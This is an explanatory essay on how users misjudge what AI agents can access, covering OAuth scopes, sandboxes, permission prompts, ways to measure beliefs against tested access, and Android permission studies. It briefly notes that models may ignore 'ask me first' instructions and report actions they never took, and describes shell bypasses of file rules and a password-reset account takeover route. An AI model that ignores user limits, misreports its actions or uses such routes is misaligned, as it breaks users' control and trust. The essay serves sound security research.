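# Measuring the Gap Between What Users Think AI Agents Can Access and What They Can

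## What an AI agent can reach and how its user finds out

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as reading mail, running commands or using a browser. People who install one give it some access to their accounts, files and devices, but they may underestimate or overestimate that access. For example, someone may think an assistant can only draft messages when it can also send them, or that it can delete a calendar when it can't. Researchers studied such errors among users of phone apps, connected online accounts and web browsers long before agents became common, and since 2025 they have begun to study users of agents as well.

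A language model on its own only produces text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how that text leads to actions. The model receives descriptions of the available tools and, when it needs one, writes a structured request known as a tool call. A separate program, the harness, runs the tool call and passes the result back to the model, which then writes its next request. One session can repeat this cycle hundreds of times.

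The harness also contains many of the controls. It can run a tool call at once, block it, or first show the user a permission prompt, which is a request to allow or deny that one action. A user who does not want to answer every time can set a standing rule, which allows, blocks or requires a prompt for a whole class of actions.

### Routes to accounts and files

An AI agent usually gets access to a user's mail, calendar and other online accounts through a consent screen. The screen uses OAuth, a standard that lets one program use part of a person's account at another service. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with the older practice of giving the outside program a password. The program got far more access than it needed, the user could not limit which data it could use or for how long, and the user could shut out one program only by changing the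 password, which shut out all of them.

Under OAuth, the outside program requests particular permissions. The user signs in through a server that the service trusts and approves the request. The server then issues an access token, a string that represents how much access the program has and for how long. The program sends this token with each request for data. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can use to get new access tokens when old ones expire, so access can last much longer than any single access token.

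The program requests a scope, which is a named bundle of access, and scopes differ greatly in how much they cover. Google's Gmail scopes range from seeing and editing labels to "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". None covers only the mail from one sender. Google's calendar scopes are similarly coarse. The broadest applies to "all the calendars you can access", which would include calendars that relatives or colleagues share with the user.

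An agent can also run as a program on the user's own computer, with the user's privileges. Unless something else limits it, it can open, change or delete whatever the user could. Zhong and colleagues distinguish two ways such an agent accesses files. The harness supplies built-in tools for common jobs like reading and editing, and it can check each use against rules about particular folders. It usually also supplies a shell, through which the model can run any command, and those rules do not apply there. If a rule stops the reading tool from opening a document, an ordinary shell command may still print it in full.

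A sandbox closes some of these openings by limiting the files and network addresses that a program can reach. The operating system normally enforces this limit. Teaching slides from UT Austin distinguish between what an agent can touch, which sandboxes control, and when it must ask, which permission prompts control. A user can have either without the other. A sandbox can also cover only some of an agent's tools. In its guidance on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the University of Vermont notes that the built-in sandbox restricts shell commands and the programs they start, but not the agent's own file-reading tool.

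Some agents work through a browser that is already logged in to websites. The agent needs no token or scope because its clicks and keystrokes come from a session the site has already accepted, and it can do much of what the user could do there by hand. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, report that one commercial agent got into Gmail this way, although they found nowhere to set permissions for its browser.

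The remaining common route is a tool server, a program that offers tools to any agent that connects to it. Most discussion of tool servers concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). According to AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol*, servers expose the tools and the host application decides how those tools reach the model and the user. A tool server may hold its own OAuth token or run on the user's computer, so an agent can also reach the same mail and files through it. The MCP specification acknowledges that the protocol opens up "arbitrary data access and code execution paths" and makes user consent one of its principles.

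Tools on such a server can carry labels like "read-only". According to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), these labels are all hints that are not guaranteed to match what the tool does, and applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### Four kinds of access

When several routes are open at once, "what the agent can access" can mean four different things. Effective access is everything the agent can read, change or send in a given installation. Granted access is what the user has allowed through settings, consent screens and prompts. Believed access is what the user thinks the agent can read, change or send. Wanted access is what the user would be willing to let it read, change or send.

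A hypothetical household shows how an assistant's access can differ from what its user expects. Ana installs an assistant on the family laptop to keep up with school letters and bills. On the consent screen, she approves one scope for reading, writing and sending mail and another for every calendar she can open, including her husband's, which he lets her edit. The assistant's developer keeps the calendar token on its own server and has written functions for handling events, but none for sharing or deleting a whole calendar. In the settings, Ana picks one folder, named Household. The harness applies her choice to its file tools, but it also gives the model a shell that runs under Ana's login with no sandbox. She then types into the chat that the assistant should ask her before it sends anything. The harness has no rule about sending, so her instruction reaches the model as text and has no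 other effect.

| | Granted | Effective | Believed | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Read, write and send | Read, write and send, without asking | Read and write; send only after she says yes | Read letters from the school and bills; write drafts |
| Calendar | See, edit, share and delete every calendar she can open | See and edit events on all of them | See, edit and delete her own calendar | Add events to her own calendar; see her husband's |
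| Files | Read and write in Household | Read and write anything her login can open | Read and write in Household | Read the bills in Household |

The access gap is the difference between believed access and effective access. A user underestimates an agent's access when the agent can do something the user thinks it cannot, and overestimates it when the agent cannot do something the user thinks it can. Ana underestimates the agent's access in all three rows, because she is wrong about sending, her husband's calendar and the rest of the laptop. She also overestimates it in the calendar row, because she took the consent screen's mention of permanent deletion literally.

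Her calendar mistake has a real counterpart. Cronofy, a company that links calendars to other software, has a help page explaining why Google's consent screen lists deleting calendars among its permissions. Some of Cronofy's functions require the full calendar scope, which includes deletion, but the company has no code that can delete a calendar. Its effective access is therefore smaller than the access the user granted. If a later version added a delete function, it would need no new approval because the user has already given it.

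The files row shows the opposite case. Ana's belief about what the assistant can open matches her settings exactly, but both are wrong, so anyone who checked her answers against the settings page would mark her correct.

The access a user wants an agent to have is a separate issue. Ana knows that the assistant can read all her mail. She would prefer that it read less, but Gmail has no scope for that. Clearer information would not change her situation, because she has no false belief to correct. Complaints that an agent "has too much access" can therefore come from people who understand its access well.

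Underestimating an agent's access also has different consequences from overestimating it. Users who underestimate it mostly end up less protected. Ana leaves scanned passports and tax returns on the laptop because she thinks the assistant can't reach them, and she sees no reason to look for a sandbox setting. Ordinary use will probably not correct her, since an assistant that doesn't need to look outside the folder behaves just like one that can't. Her error starts to matter when the model makes a mistake or follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message or web page (prompt injection).

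Overestimating an agent's access mostly makes the agent less useful. A person who thinks a calendar assistant might wipe the family calendar may refuse to install it, or may go on entering appointments by hand. Often the error is easy to discover, because the user asks for something and the agent fails to do it. The error is worse when the user relies on access the agent lacks and sees no sign of failure. If Ana assumes that the assistant checks the school's website for closures but it can't open that site, she will find out on a morning when the school is shut. Underestimation usually seems to be the more dangerous error, but the stakes depend on the item, and a wrong belief about access to a folder of recipes hardly matters in either direction.

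### Why an agent is hard to picture

In research on human-computer interaction, a mental model is a person's picture of a system, which they use to explain what the system has done and predict what it will do next. It can be incomplete or false and still work well enough day to day. For example, many people turn a thermostat far up because they believe the room will warm faster, and they keep believing this because the room does get warm. Believed access is the part of a person's mental model of an agent that concerns what the agent can reach, and false beliefs about it can persist in the same way. Interviews and a survey of software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see, and most of an agent's unused access is invisible.

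It is easier to picture what a phone app can access, partly because each app has a fairly settled purpose. A map app, for example, obviously needs the user's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why the two usual ways of granting phone permissions suit agents poorly. Granting permissions at installation relies on the developer knowing in advance what the app will need. Granting them while the app is running relies on the app needing only a handful of things. An agent works out what it needs during the task, from the request and from whatever its tools return, and one request may call for many pieces of data. Booking a flight can involve the traveller's name, date of birth and card number, and a careless or malicious booking tool may also ask for a passport number that a domestic flight does not require. Wu and colleagues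 expect people to form different mental models of these agents than they formed of older voice assistants, which carried out only limited tasks on their own.

Permissions that sound modest on their own can also combine to give an agent access that no consent screen shows. An agent that can read mail and use a browser, for example, can request a password reset from a shop's website, open the email that arrives and take over the shop account. A list of individual permissions will miss this kind of access, so a user would have to think through the combinations to find it. An agent with a shell has too many combinations for anyone to do that.

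Whether "ask me first" limits an agent depends on where the user puts the instruction, even though it sounds like a limit and would be one between two people. Anthropic explains in its documentation for Claude Code that the program enforces permission rules, while instructions to the model shape what the model attempts without changing what the program allows. An "ask" rule in the settings makes the program stop and show a prompt whenever a tool call matches the rule. If the user types the same request into the conversation, they are relying on the model to comply. OpenClaw, which makes a personal assistant that people run on their own machines, likewise describes written guardrails in the model's instructions as "soft guidance only". As Zhong and colleagues note, a model may acknowledge an instruction and then ignore it, and in a long session the harness may drop the instruction when it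 condenses the earlier conversation to save space. The user's screen shows the same instruction whether or not the model still has it or follows it.

### Where a user could find out

A user has roughly five places to learn what an agent can reach, and they come at different moments.

- The consent screen appears when the user connects an account, and it gives the service's own description of each scope the agent requests.
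- Settings pages are open at any time, and there may be several. On a page of its own, Google lets account holders review the types of data they agreed to share with an outside app and remove the app's access, although the app may keep what it already has. The agent has separate settings for its tools; Claude Code, for example, has a dialog that lists every permission rule and the file it comes from.
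- A permission prompt appears in the middle of a task. A typical one in Claude Code shows a short description, "Run the test suite", with the exact command beneath it, and offers a choice between allowing it once, allowing similar commands from then on, switching to automated review (in which a model decides in the user's place) and refusing.
- An activity log records what the agent has already done. OpenClaw, for instance, keeps transcripts of its sessions as files on the user's disk.
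- Documentation describes what the product can do in general. OpenClaw's security guide has stated outright that the assistant can run arbitrary shell commands, read and write files, use network services and, if the user connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. A later version, OpenClaw's *Security*, adds that an agent with the messaging tool can by default send across conversations and from one messaging service to another.

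## Ways to measure what users believe against what is true

Measuring an access gap requires two lists covering the same items, one of what an agent can do in a particular installation and one of what its user thinks it can do there. Lowens, Scarnecchia and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for Facebook in *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook*. With the consent of 195 participants, a browser extension read 18 privacy settings from each person's account. For each setting, such as who could see their future posts, participants stated the value they expected before seeing the real one. Every participant was wrong about at least one setting, with an average of 5.74 mismatches, and people often thought their accounts were more private than they were. Rao, Schaub and colleagues (2016), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, had earlier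 compared people's expectations of websites' data practices with the actual practices.

The average of 5.74 probably overstates how often people are wrong about Facebook settings in general, because Lowens and colleagues chose some of the 18 settings for having surprised people in earlier interviews and counted "I don't know" as a mismatch. An agent study would do better to report uncertainty separately, since users who are unsure are probably more likely to check than users with a firm false belief. It would also have to examine more than the settings, because in the household described earlier, Ana's choice of one folder did not determine what her assistant could open.

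### Testing what the agent can do

The tester first inspects the setup and records the agent's version, the scopes of each connected account, the permission rules, the tool servers and whether a sandbox is running. This shows what access the agent has been granted and suggests what to test. Inspection can't establish what the agent can access when a model, rather than a rule, determines what may run. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer such model-based guardrails as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

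The tester then tries each action with harmless markers. To check reading, they can put a file containing a random string outside the permitted folder and ask the agent to fetch it. If the agent returns the string, it had access. To check sending, they can have the agent email an address they control and see whether the message arrives. A dummy event on a shared calendar works the same way.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, ran tests of this kind on three coding agents. Each run started in a fresh container, a sealed environment with its own files and no internet access. They fixed the product versions and tested each permission mode separately. They judged results by the state of the container afterwards and ignored the agent's own account, which can include actions it never took. They counted an action as blocked only after confirming that the agent had attempted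 it, because otherwise an agent that never tried would look the same as one the harness had stopped.

In some runs, Li and colleagues replaced the model with a script that issued tool calls directly. These runs showed what the harness would permit whatever a model chose to do, which can differ a lot from what happens with a real model. A scripted shell command reached an internal network address under all three products, but one product's agent, running a real model, never attempted this in five runs. The scripted result is the relevant one for effective access, since a different task or a hidden instruction might lead the model to try. Li and colleagues also confirmed that a shell can bypass the limits on a file tool, so a tester has to try every route before recording that an agent can't do something.

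Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a single success proves that access exists. Li and colleagues calculated that even when a real-model test gives the same result five times out of five, the 95% interval for the true rate extends down to 57%. By the same arithmetic, an action that failed all five times might still succeed in up to 43% of attempts. Mistakes in the answer key will therefore mostly be false "cannot" entries, which will make some users who were right appear to have overestimated the agent.

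A container with the same version and settings as the agent on a user's laptop may still lack a tool server or browser login that the laptop has. The next update can also change the results.

### Finding out what the user thinks

Interviews are the best way to discover beliefs that the researcher did not anticipate. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, recommend opening with a question too broad to contain a hint. In a project on electricity meters, their interviewers began with "What have you heard about smart meters?" and learned that people expected feedback on individual appliances. Opening questions that revealed what the meters were for would have corrected this misconception before anyone recorded it. An interviewer could similarly ask Ana what her assistant can do on the laptop, and follow up only by asking her to say more. In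 the *PrivWeb* (2025) interviews about agents that operate a screen, researchers went on to ask users what they thought the agents collected, transmitted, shared and stored.

Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say that ten to fifteen interviews are often enough to reveal the most common beliefs, but too few to estimate how common each one is. They advise against using focus groups to find out what people believe, because participants hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share.

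The interviewer also has to avoid explaining the system, which experts find especially hard. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people think aloud while using the assistant built into a web browser. The researchers answered questions about how to use the assistant but not about how it worked. But their introduction included a demonstration in which the assistant looked up the weather and remembered the previous question, so participants had already learned about two of its abilities. Some such teaching is probably unavoidable, and researchers can leave the affected items out of the score.

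Drawing tasks can reveal beliefs that people find hard to put into words. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) describes drawing as a way to bring out mental models that structured interviews often miss, although the results can be ambiguous. If Ana drew an arrow from the assistant to "my files", it could mean access to one folder or the whole disk, and the interviewer would have to ask which. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) combined drawing with interviews and showed participants specific attacks only at the end. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) cite earlier work in which good drawings did not go with good predictions, and they recommend using more than one method.

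Yes/no items are much easier to compare with test results. In each one, users predict whether the assistant can do something specific, such as send an email without asking first. The condition "without asking first" matters because the answer may be different without it. "Can" is also safer wording than "do you expect it to", which some people will read as a question about what they want. The vignette study by Wu and colleagues, for instance, measured data-sharing preferences, which are closer to wanted access than to believed access.

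Such items are weak because people can guess and because the wording suggests answers. Someone who has never thought about sending may infer from the question that it is possible. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom prefer true/false statements to multiple choice because they offer fewer cues, but warn that people who repeatedly see a false statement may later remember it as true.

Confidence ratings help to separate knowledge from guesses. In *Better Beware*, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2019) showed people 40 emails and asked whether each was phishing (a message that impersonates someone to steal information or install malicious software), what they would do with it, how bad the consequences of falling for it would be, and how confident they were, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. They scored confidence in two ways. Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of answers that were right,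 and resolution measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose Ana is 90% sure of ten answers and 60% sure of ten others, and gets seven right in each set. Her calibration is only moderately off, but her resolution is zero because the answers she was surest of were no more likely to be right. Participants in the study showed roughly this pattern, with reasonable calibration but poor resolution.

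Asking people how well they understand an agent is even easier but much less informative. Hoffman and colleagues note that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, and that having them explain the system can correct this. Interviews and surveys like those in *Let the Agent Do It?* help show how people reason, but a tester would still have to check whether that reasoning is true of their installation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants to rate how clearly they understood what each decision allowed and separately recorded their decisions on 18 scripted actions, so a reader can compare the two.

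To collect surprise ratings, a method used for phone apps, researchers first show people what an agent can actually access and then ask whether they expected it. But people may misremember what they believed a minute earlier, and they may say they are "surprised" when they only mean that they disapprove.

Users' behaviour can reveal beliefs they don't think to state. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), some users gave an agent only the first step of a task because they believed it needed to be given one step at a time. A researcher can also have the agent ask to open something its task doesn't need, and see who approves. Approval is hard to interpret, though, because the user may have misjudged what the request allows, understood it and trusted the agent, or not read it.

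### Scoring the answers

Suppose a researcher tests 20 actions on Ana's laptop and finds that the assistant can do 12 of them. Ana says it can do 8, and she is right about 7 of those 8.

| | Assistant can | Assistant can't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana says it can | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Ana says it can't | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Her accuracy is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Her underestimation rate is the share of real accesses she missed, 5/12 or 42%. Her overestimation rate is the share of impossible actions she thought possible, 1/8 or 12.5%. (The 8 here is the number of actions the assistant can't do, which happens to equal the number of times she said it could.)

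Ben, a neighbour, has an identical installation. He correctly identifies 11 of the 12 real accesses but also believes that 5 of the 8 impossible ones are real. He too has 14 right answers and 70% accuracy, yet his underestimation rate is 8% and his overestimation rate is 62.5%. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the two neighbours err in opposite directions. It also depends on the mix of items. A person who answered "it can" every time would score 60% on this list, and 90% if 18 of the 20 items were real accesses.

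Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separately measures how well users distinguish what an agent can access from what it can't, and whether they lean towards answering "it can" or "it can't". It assumes that each item gives the user an impression of how likely the agent is to have that access. These impressions vary, but on average access seems more likely when the agent really has it. The user answers "it can" whenever the impression passes some threshold.

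In the simplest version, the impressions form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their means. If the midpoint between the curves is zero, the mean is d′/2 for real accesses and −d′/2 for impossible ones. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a positive c means the user leans towards "it can't". Let H be the share of real accesses to which the user answers "it can", and F the share of impossible actions to which they give the same answer. Then:

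H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Writing z for its inverse gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding them, gives:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For Ana, H is 7/12 and F is 1/8, so z(H) is about 0.21 and z(F) about −1.15. Her d′ is about 1.36 and her c about 0.47, a lean towards "it can't". Ben's d′ is about 1.06 and his c about −0.85, a lean towards "it can". He is slightly worse than Ana at telling the items apart, but they differ more in which way they lean.

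People seem to differ in this way when they judge emails. In *The Geometry of Suspicion*, participants had broadly similar sensitivity to phishing but very different thresholds. *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions* (Canfield and Fischhoff, 2018) weighed costs and benefits and suggested that reducing response bias has a greater net benefit than raising sensitivity. Warning users to assume that an agent can reach everything on the laptop would mostly move their threshold, which would correct some of Ana's errors but make Ben's worse. An accurate list of what the agent can and can't do should raise d′ for both.

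With 20 items, a single answer can change one person's d′ substantially. If Ana had wrongly said "it can" to one more impossible action, her d′ would have fallen from 1.36 to 0.88. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 makes z infinite, so researchers often add half an answer to each count and one to each total before calculating. That correction alone lowers Ana's d′ to 1.16. Her errors also aren't independent, since one false belief about the folder setting can produce several wrong answers. It makes more sense to estimate d′ and c across many users and report the plain error rates alongside them.

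None of these figures accounts for how much each item matters. Suppose the researcher weights each real access by the harm it could do, from 1 (minor) to 3 (serious). Ana missed that the assistant can send mail without asking (3), open her passport scans (3), delete photos outside the Household folder (2), and see (1) and change (2) her husband's appointments. These five weights add up to 11, out of 20 for all 12 real accesses, so her weighted underestimation is 55%, against 42% unweighted. The weights are judgements, and a researcher who set them after seeing the answers could skew the result. It is better to fix them in advance and report both the weighted and unweighted figures.

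### Comprehension, decisions and harm

All these scores measure comprehension, which is whether the user knows what the agent can do. They don't measure decision quality, which is whether the user allows, refuses and configures things in line with what they want, or harm, such as a leaked document. Each of the three can change without the others. Ana might learn that the assistant can open her passport scans and still leave them where they are, because moving them is a chore. A user who refuses every request will make few dangerous decisions even without understanding what the agent can do, but will get little use out of it. And many people who decide badly will come to no harm, because no attacker targets them and the model makes no serious mistake.

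Phishing research shows that people's judgments about emails, their decisions about what to do with them, and the security of their computers can be only loosely connected. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) found that people performed differently when they judged emails than when they decided what to do with them. *Replication* (Canfield, Davis and colleagues, 2017) then used the test with people who had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Their scores for telling phishing from legitimate email were unrelated to the malicious software, web addresses and files found on those computers.

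*Better Beware* reanalysed the same data using a different score, resolution, and did find a link. People with better resolution were less likely to have malicious files. Knowing which of their answers to doubt may therefore protect people more than getting a few extra answers right. But this is a correlation among 98 people, found in a reanalysis, so it needs to be replicated.

With agents, a further problem is that users may not apply what they understand when they are busy or tired. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, how closely practitioners watched their agents depended partly on time and fatigue. A comprehension test taken without those pressures would miss this effect. A count of incidents therefore can't by itself show how many came from misunderstanding.

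### A study that would measure all three

A full study would start from real installations and follow their users for a few months.

1. The researchers draw installations at random, probably with help from the agent's maker or from employers who manage the computers.
2. They record each user's beliefs before disclosing anything about access. An open question comes first, then yes/no items in random order with confidence ratings, and finally questions about what the user would want.
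3. On the same day they copy the configuration and test it with markers. The testers don't see the user's answers.
4. They assign users at random to disclosure designs. One group sees the product's current settings page, another gets a plain list of what the tests found, another watches the agent fetch a marker file from outside its folder, and a control group sees nothing new.
5. They test comprehension at once and again after a month, and retest the agent in case an update has changed the right answers.
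6. Some weeks later, during ordinary work, the agent asks for something its task doesn't call for.

Sampling would be the hardest part to get right. Lowens and colleagues invited 400 people, of whom 201 completed the survey. They acknowledge that having to install an unknown extension may have affected who took part, and people who refuse to install one may well hold different beliefs about what software can access. Their invitation avoided mentioning privacy. An invitation to an agent study should similarly avoid mentioning access, so that people don't check their settings first.

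This design records every belief before disclosing anything, unlike the Facebook study, which revealed each setting before asking about the next. A user who has just discovered three unexpected capabilities might reasonably start answering "it can" to every question. Lowens and colleagues found no effect of order, but all their participants saw the settings in the same order. Random assignment is necessary because people who choose to read a settings page probably differ from people who don't.

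Users can also learn from taking the immediate test, which would inflate their scores a month later. To check for this, the researchers could let a random half of each group skip the immediate test. If that half did just as well on the delayed test, the others had learned little from the immediate one.

For the last step, the assistant might ask to open a marker folder labelled "Passports" while summarising a school letter. On another day, it should ask for something the task does need, because otherwise a disclosure that makes people refuse everything would look like a success. The researchers can then calculate d′ and c for these decisions as they did for beliefs. Participants would have to agree beforehand that the study may include staged requests, and the folder should contain no real documents.

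The number of users needed depends on the outcome being measured. Researchers would need about 170 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrongful approvals from 60% to 45%, at the usual 5% significance level. If 2% of users suffered a harmful incident during the study and a better disclosure halved that rate, they would need about 2,300 users in each group to have the same chance of detecting the drop.

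## What Android users noticed, understood and expected of app permissions

Until 2015, Android showed users a list of what an app would be able to use before they installed it, and they had to accept the whole list or cancel. Researchers could therefore ask people what they had just allowed and check their answers against the list. The operating system enforces these permissions, so an app without permission to send text messages can't send them on its own. This makes the list an imperfect guide to effective access, but often a better one than an agent's settings page.

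### The list at installation

Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps and interviewed 25 others in a coffee shop. In the survey, 17.5% reported looking at permissions the last time they installed an app. Because people may overstate such habits, the interviewers also asked participants to install a coupon app on their own phones and talk through the process, and watched them without mentioning permissions. Of the 24 people in this analysis, 4 looked at the list of permissions, 10 knew about it but ignored it, and 10 didn't know it existed. Three of those who ignored it said they used to read it but had stopped, perhaps because nearly every app showed one.

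To test comprehension, the survey asked each person three questions, drawn from a set of 11, about what a permission allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three questions got them all right, and 21% of answers were fully correct. A fully correct answer had to include every permitted action and nothing else, and 53% of answers included at least one correct action. Many errors seemed to come from the large category heading above each permission. The permission to place phone calls came under "Services that cost you money", and 32% of respondents thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it let the app place calls.

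The researchers wrote the camera permission question believing that the permission let an app take new pictures but gave it no access to old ones. They later discovered that any app could view or edit the photo library without any permission, and had to correct the answer key. Under the original key, anyone who knew this would have lost marks.

One interview question came close to measuring an access gap. Participants chose an app they had recently used, read its permissions aloud and explained them. The interviewer then asked whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge. Three of the four people whose apps could do this said they couldn't, an underestimation rate of 75%, although four apps are far too few for a reliable rate. Among the 21 people whose apps couldn't send texts this way, 11 said they could, an overestimation rate of 52%. Overall, 9 of the 25 participants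 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

Six of the people who overestimated their app said that some other permission must include texting. One reasoned that the app could presumably send a message because it had network access. Felt and colleagues pointed out that a user can rule out an ability only by knowing that a separate permission for it exists. Android had 134 permissions at the time, and they recommended shortening the list enough for people to remember it.

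People's actions on permissions were only loosely related to their understanding of them. In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have once decided against an app because of its permissions, but only 5 of the 25 interviewees could describe such a case in any detail. Two of those five explained permissions very poorly, and one of them explained none correctly.

### Expected access and stated purpose

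Lin, Amini and colleagues (2012), in *Expectation and Purpose*, removed the problem of inattention by paying people to read. Among the 100 most downloaded Android apps, they found 134 pairs of an app and a resource it used, considering four resources: the contact list, the phone's unique ID, its precise GPS location and its approximate location from the network. The participants were 179 Android users on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw each app's description and screenshots.

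For each pair of app and resource, about 20 people said whether they would expect the app to use the resource. They then learned that it did, guessed why, and rated how comfortable they were with this, from −2 to +2. The researchers told about 20 other people the purpose instead of having them guess, and asked for the same rating. The researchers had worked out the purpose by tracking where the data went.

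Only 5% of people expected a popular flashlight app to use their approximate location, and average comfort with this was −1.25. Across all the pairs, the share of people who expected an access correlated with average comfort at 0.91, though correlations between averages are usually higher than correlations between individual answers. People who had used an app before were not significantly better at predicting what it accessed.

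The study could detect when participants underestimated what apps accessed, but not when they overestimated it. Every pair was a real access, so a participant who expected every app to use everything would have looked perfectly informed.

Participants were fairly good at guessing why an app used a resource when it served the app's main function. For GPS location, 74% of such guesses were right. When an app used the phone's ID only for advertising or market analysis, 22% guessed correctly and 58% had no idea. Telling people the purpose made them more comfortable with all four resources:

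| Resource | Average comfort, purpose not given | Average comfort, purpose given |
|---|---|---|
| Phone's unique ID | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| Contact list | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| Approximate location | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| GPS location | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The change was largest for a few harmless but puzzling uses. Comfort with a dictionary app's use of location rose from −0.83 to 0.80 once people knew that the app used it to show which words others nearby were looking up.

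Lin and colleagues then designed a replacement for the installation screen. It listed only the more sensitive resources, described them in plainer words, gave the purpose of each and showed the percentage of earlier participants who had been surprised by the access. In a test with five apps and 67 people, those who saw the new screen were better at identifying which resources an app used. For the flashlight app, average accuracy was 0.86, compared with 0.58 for Android's own screen, and people took no longer to read the new one. This is good evidence that a better screen can improve comprehension among people who read it. But the new screen changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gain came from stating the purpose.

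### Why the same permission can be welcome or unwelcome

Neither of these studies observed what apps did in daily use. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. For 75% of requests the user had no sign that the app was running, and for 60% the screen was off. Android displayed an icon when an app used GPS, but apps mostly found the location in other ways, so the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests.

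The phones also took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants looked at their screenshots and picked, from five options, what the app had been accessing. They were right 44% of the time when the app was visible and 29% when it was in the background, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then revealed the answer and asked whether participants had expected the access and whether they would have blocked it. The question about blocking concerns whether participants wanted the access, which the two earlier studies had addressed only through comfort ratings and decisions not to install.

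Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 accesses they judged from screenshots, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. For about half of the accesses they would have blocked, they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing, and for about a third they considered the data too private. They would have blocked 43% of accesses by apps in the background, compared with 29% of accesses by apps they could see.

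Wijesekera and colleagues explain this pattern with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, each setting where information flows, such as a clinic, a workplace or a friendship, has norms about who may receive what, about whom and on what terms. A flow is acceptable when it fits those norms. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but would be outraged if the same results reached an employer.

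On this view, whether location is private depends on the context. One participant was glad that an app used it to pick the nearest stop, which saved scrolling through a list, while another couldn't see why an alarm clock needed it. Both apps would have asked for the same permission. The statistics weakly support this view. When the screen was on, a model based on the person, the app and whether the app was visible predicted blocking slightly better than one that also included the type of permission. The type of permission mattered more when the screen was off.

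Wijesekera and colleagues treat a flow that defies a user's expectations as a breach of contextual integrity. Expectations are easier to measure than norms, but the two can differ. Someone may expect a free game to track them for advertising and still object, and the dictionary app surprised people who did not mind. In the phone study, participants who found accesses less expected wanted to block more of them, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.39). Saying "block" in an exit survey also has no consequences, whereas blocking an app in use may break a feature, so the 35% of accesses that participants said they would block is probably higher than the share they would have refused in practice.

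### From one list to requests during use

In 2015, Android 6.0 began asking for sensitive permissions while the app was running, as iPhones had done since 2012. When a request appears just after someone taps a camera button, the reason for it is clear. According to Felt and colleagues, Android's designers had originally avoided requests of this kind because they feared that frequent prompts would teach people to approve anything, an effect called habituation. In the phone logs, apps used the 12 sensitive permissions about once every 20 seconds, which is too often for the system to ask every time. Android and iPhones therefore usually ask once and then allow later accesses, including those in situations the user wasn't thinking about when they agreed.

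Android users approve most permission requests. *Exploring decision making with android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues, 2017) followed 157 people for six weeks and found that they accepted 84%. *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2021) recorded about 36,000 decisions that 1,719 people in ten countries made on their own phones over 30 days each. They refused 16.7% of requests overall, 26.9% of those they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. For 24% of the requests they approved, they would have preferred to grant only temporary access, so even an informed approval can give an app more access than the user wants it to have.

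Cao and colleagues also asked participants which permissions they expected just after installing an app. They counted every permission that the participant expected, the app later requested, or both. For six common permissions, 68% to 83% of these were expected but never requested. Some of those apps may have had the permission but not needed it that month, so the figures probably exaggerate how much people overestimate apps. Where participants answered both at installation and when a request appeared, 25% of cases were ones where they hadn't expected the permission at installation but said they expected the request when it came. This suggests that asking during use helps people expect a request, although they answered after deciding whether to allow it, when the request may have seemed more obvious than it was.

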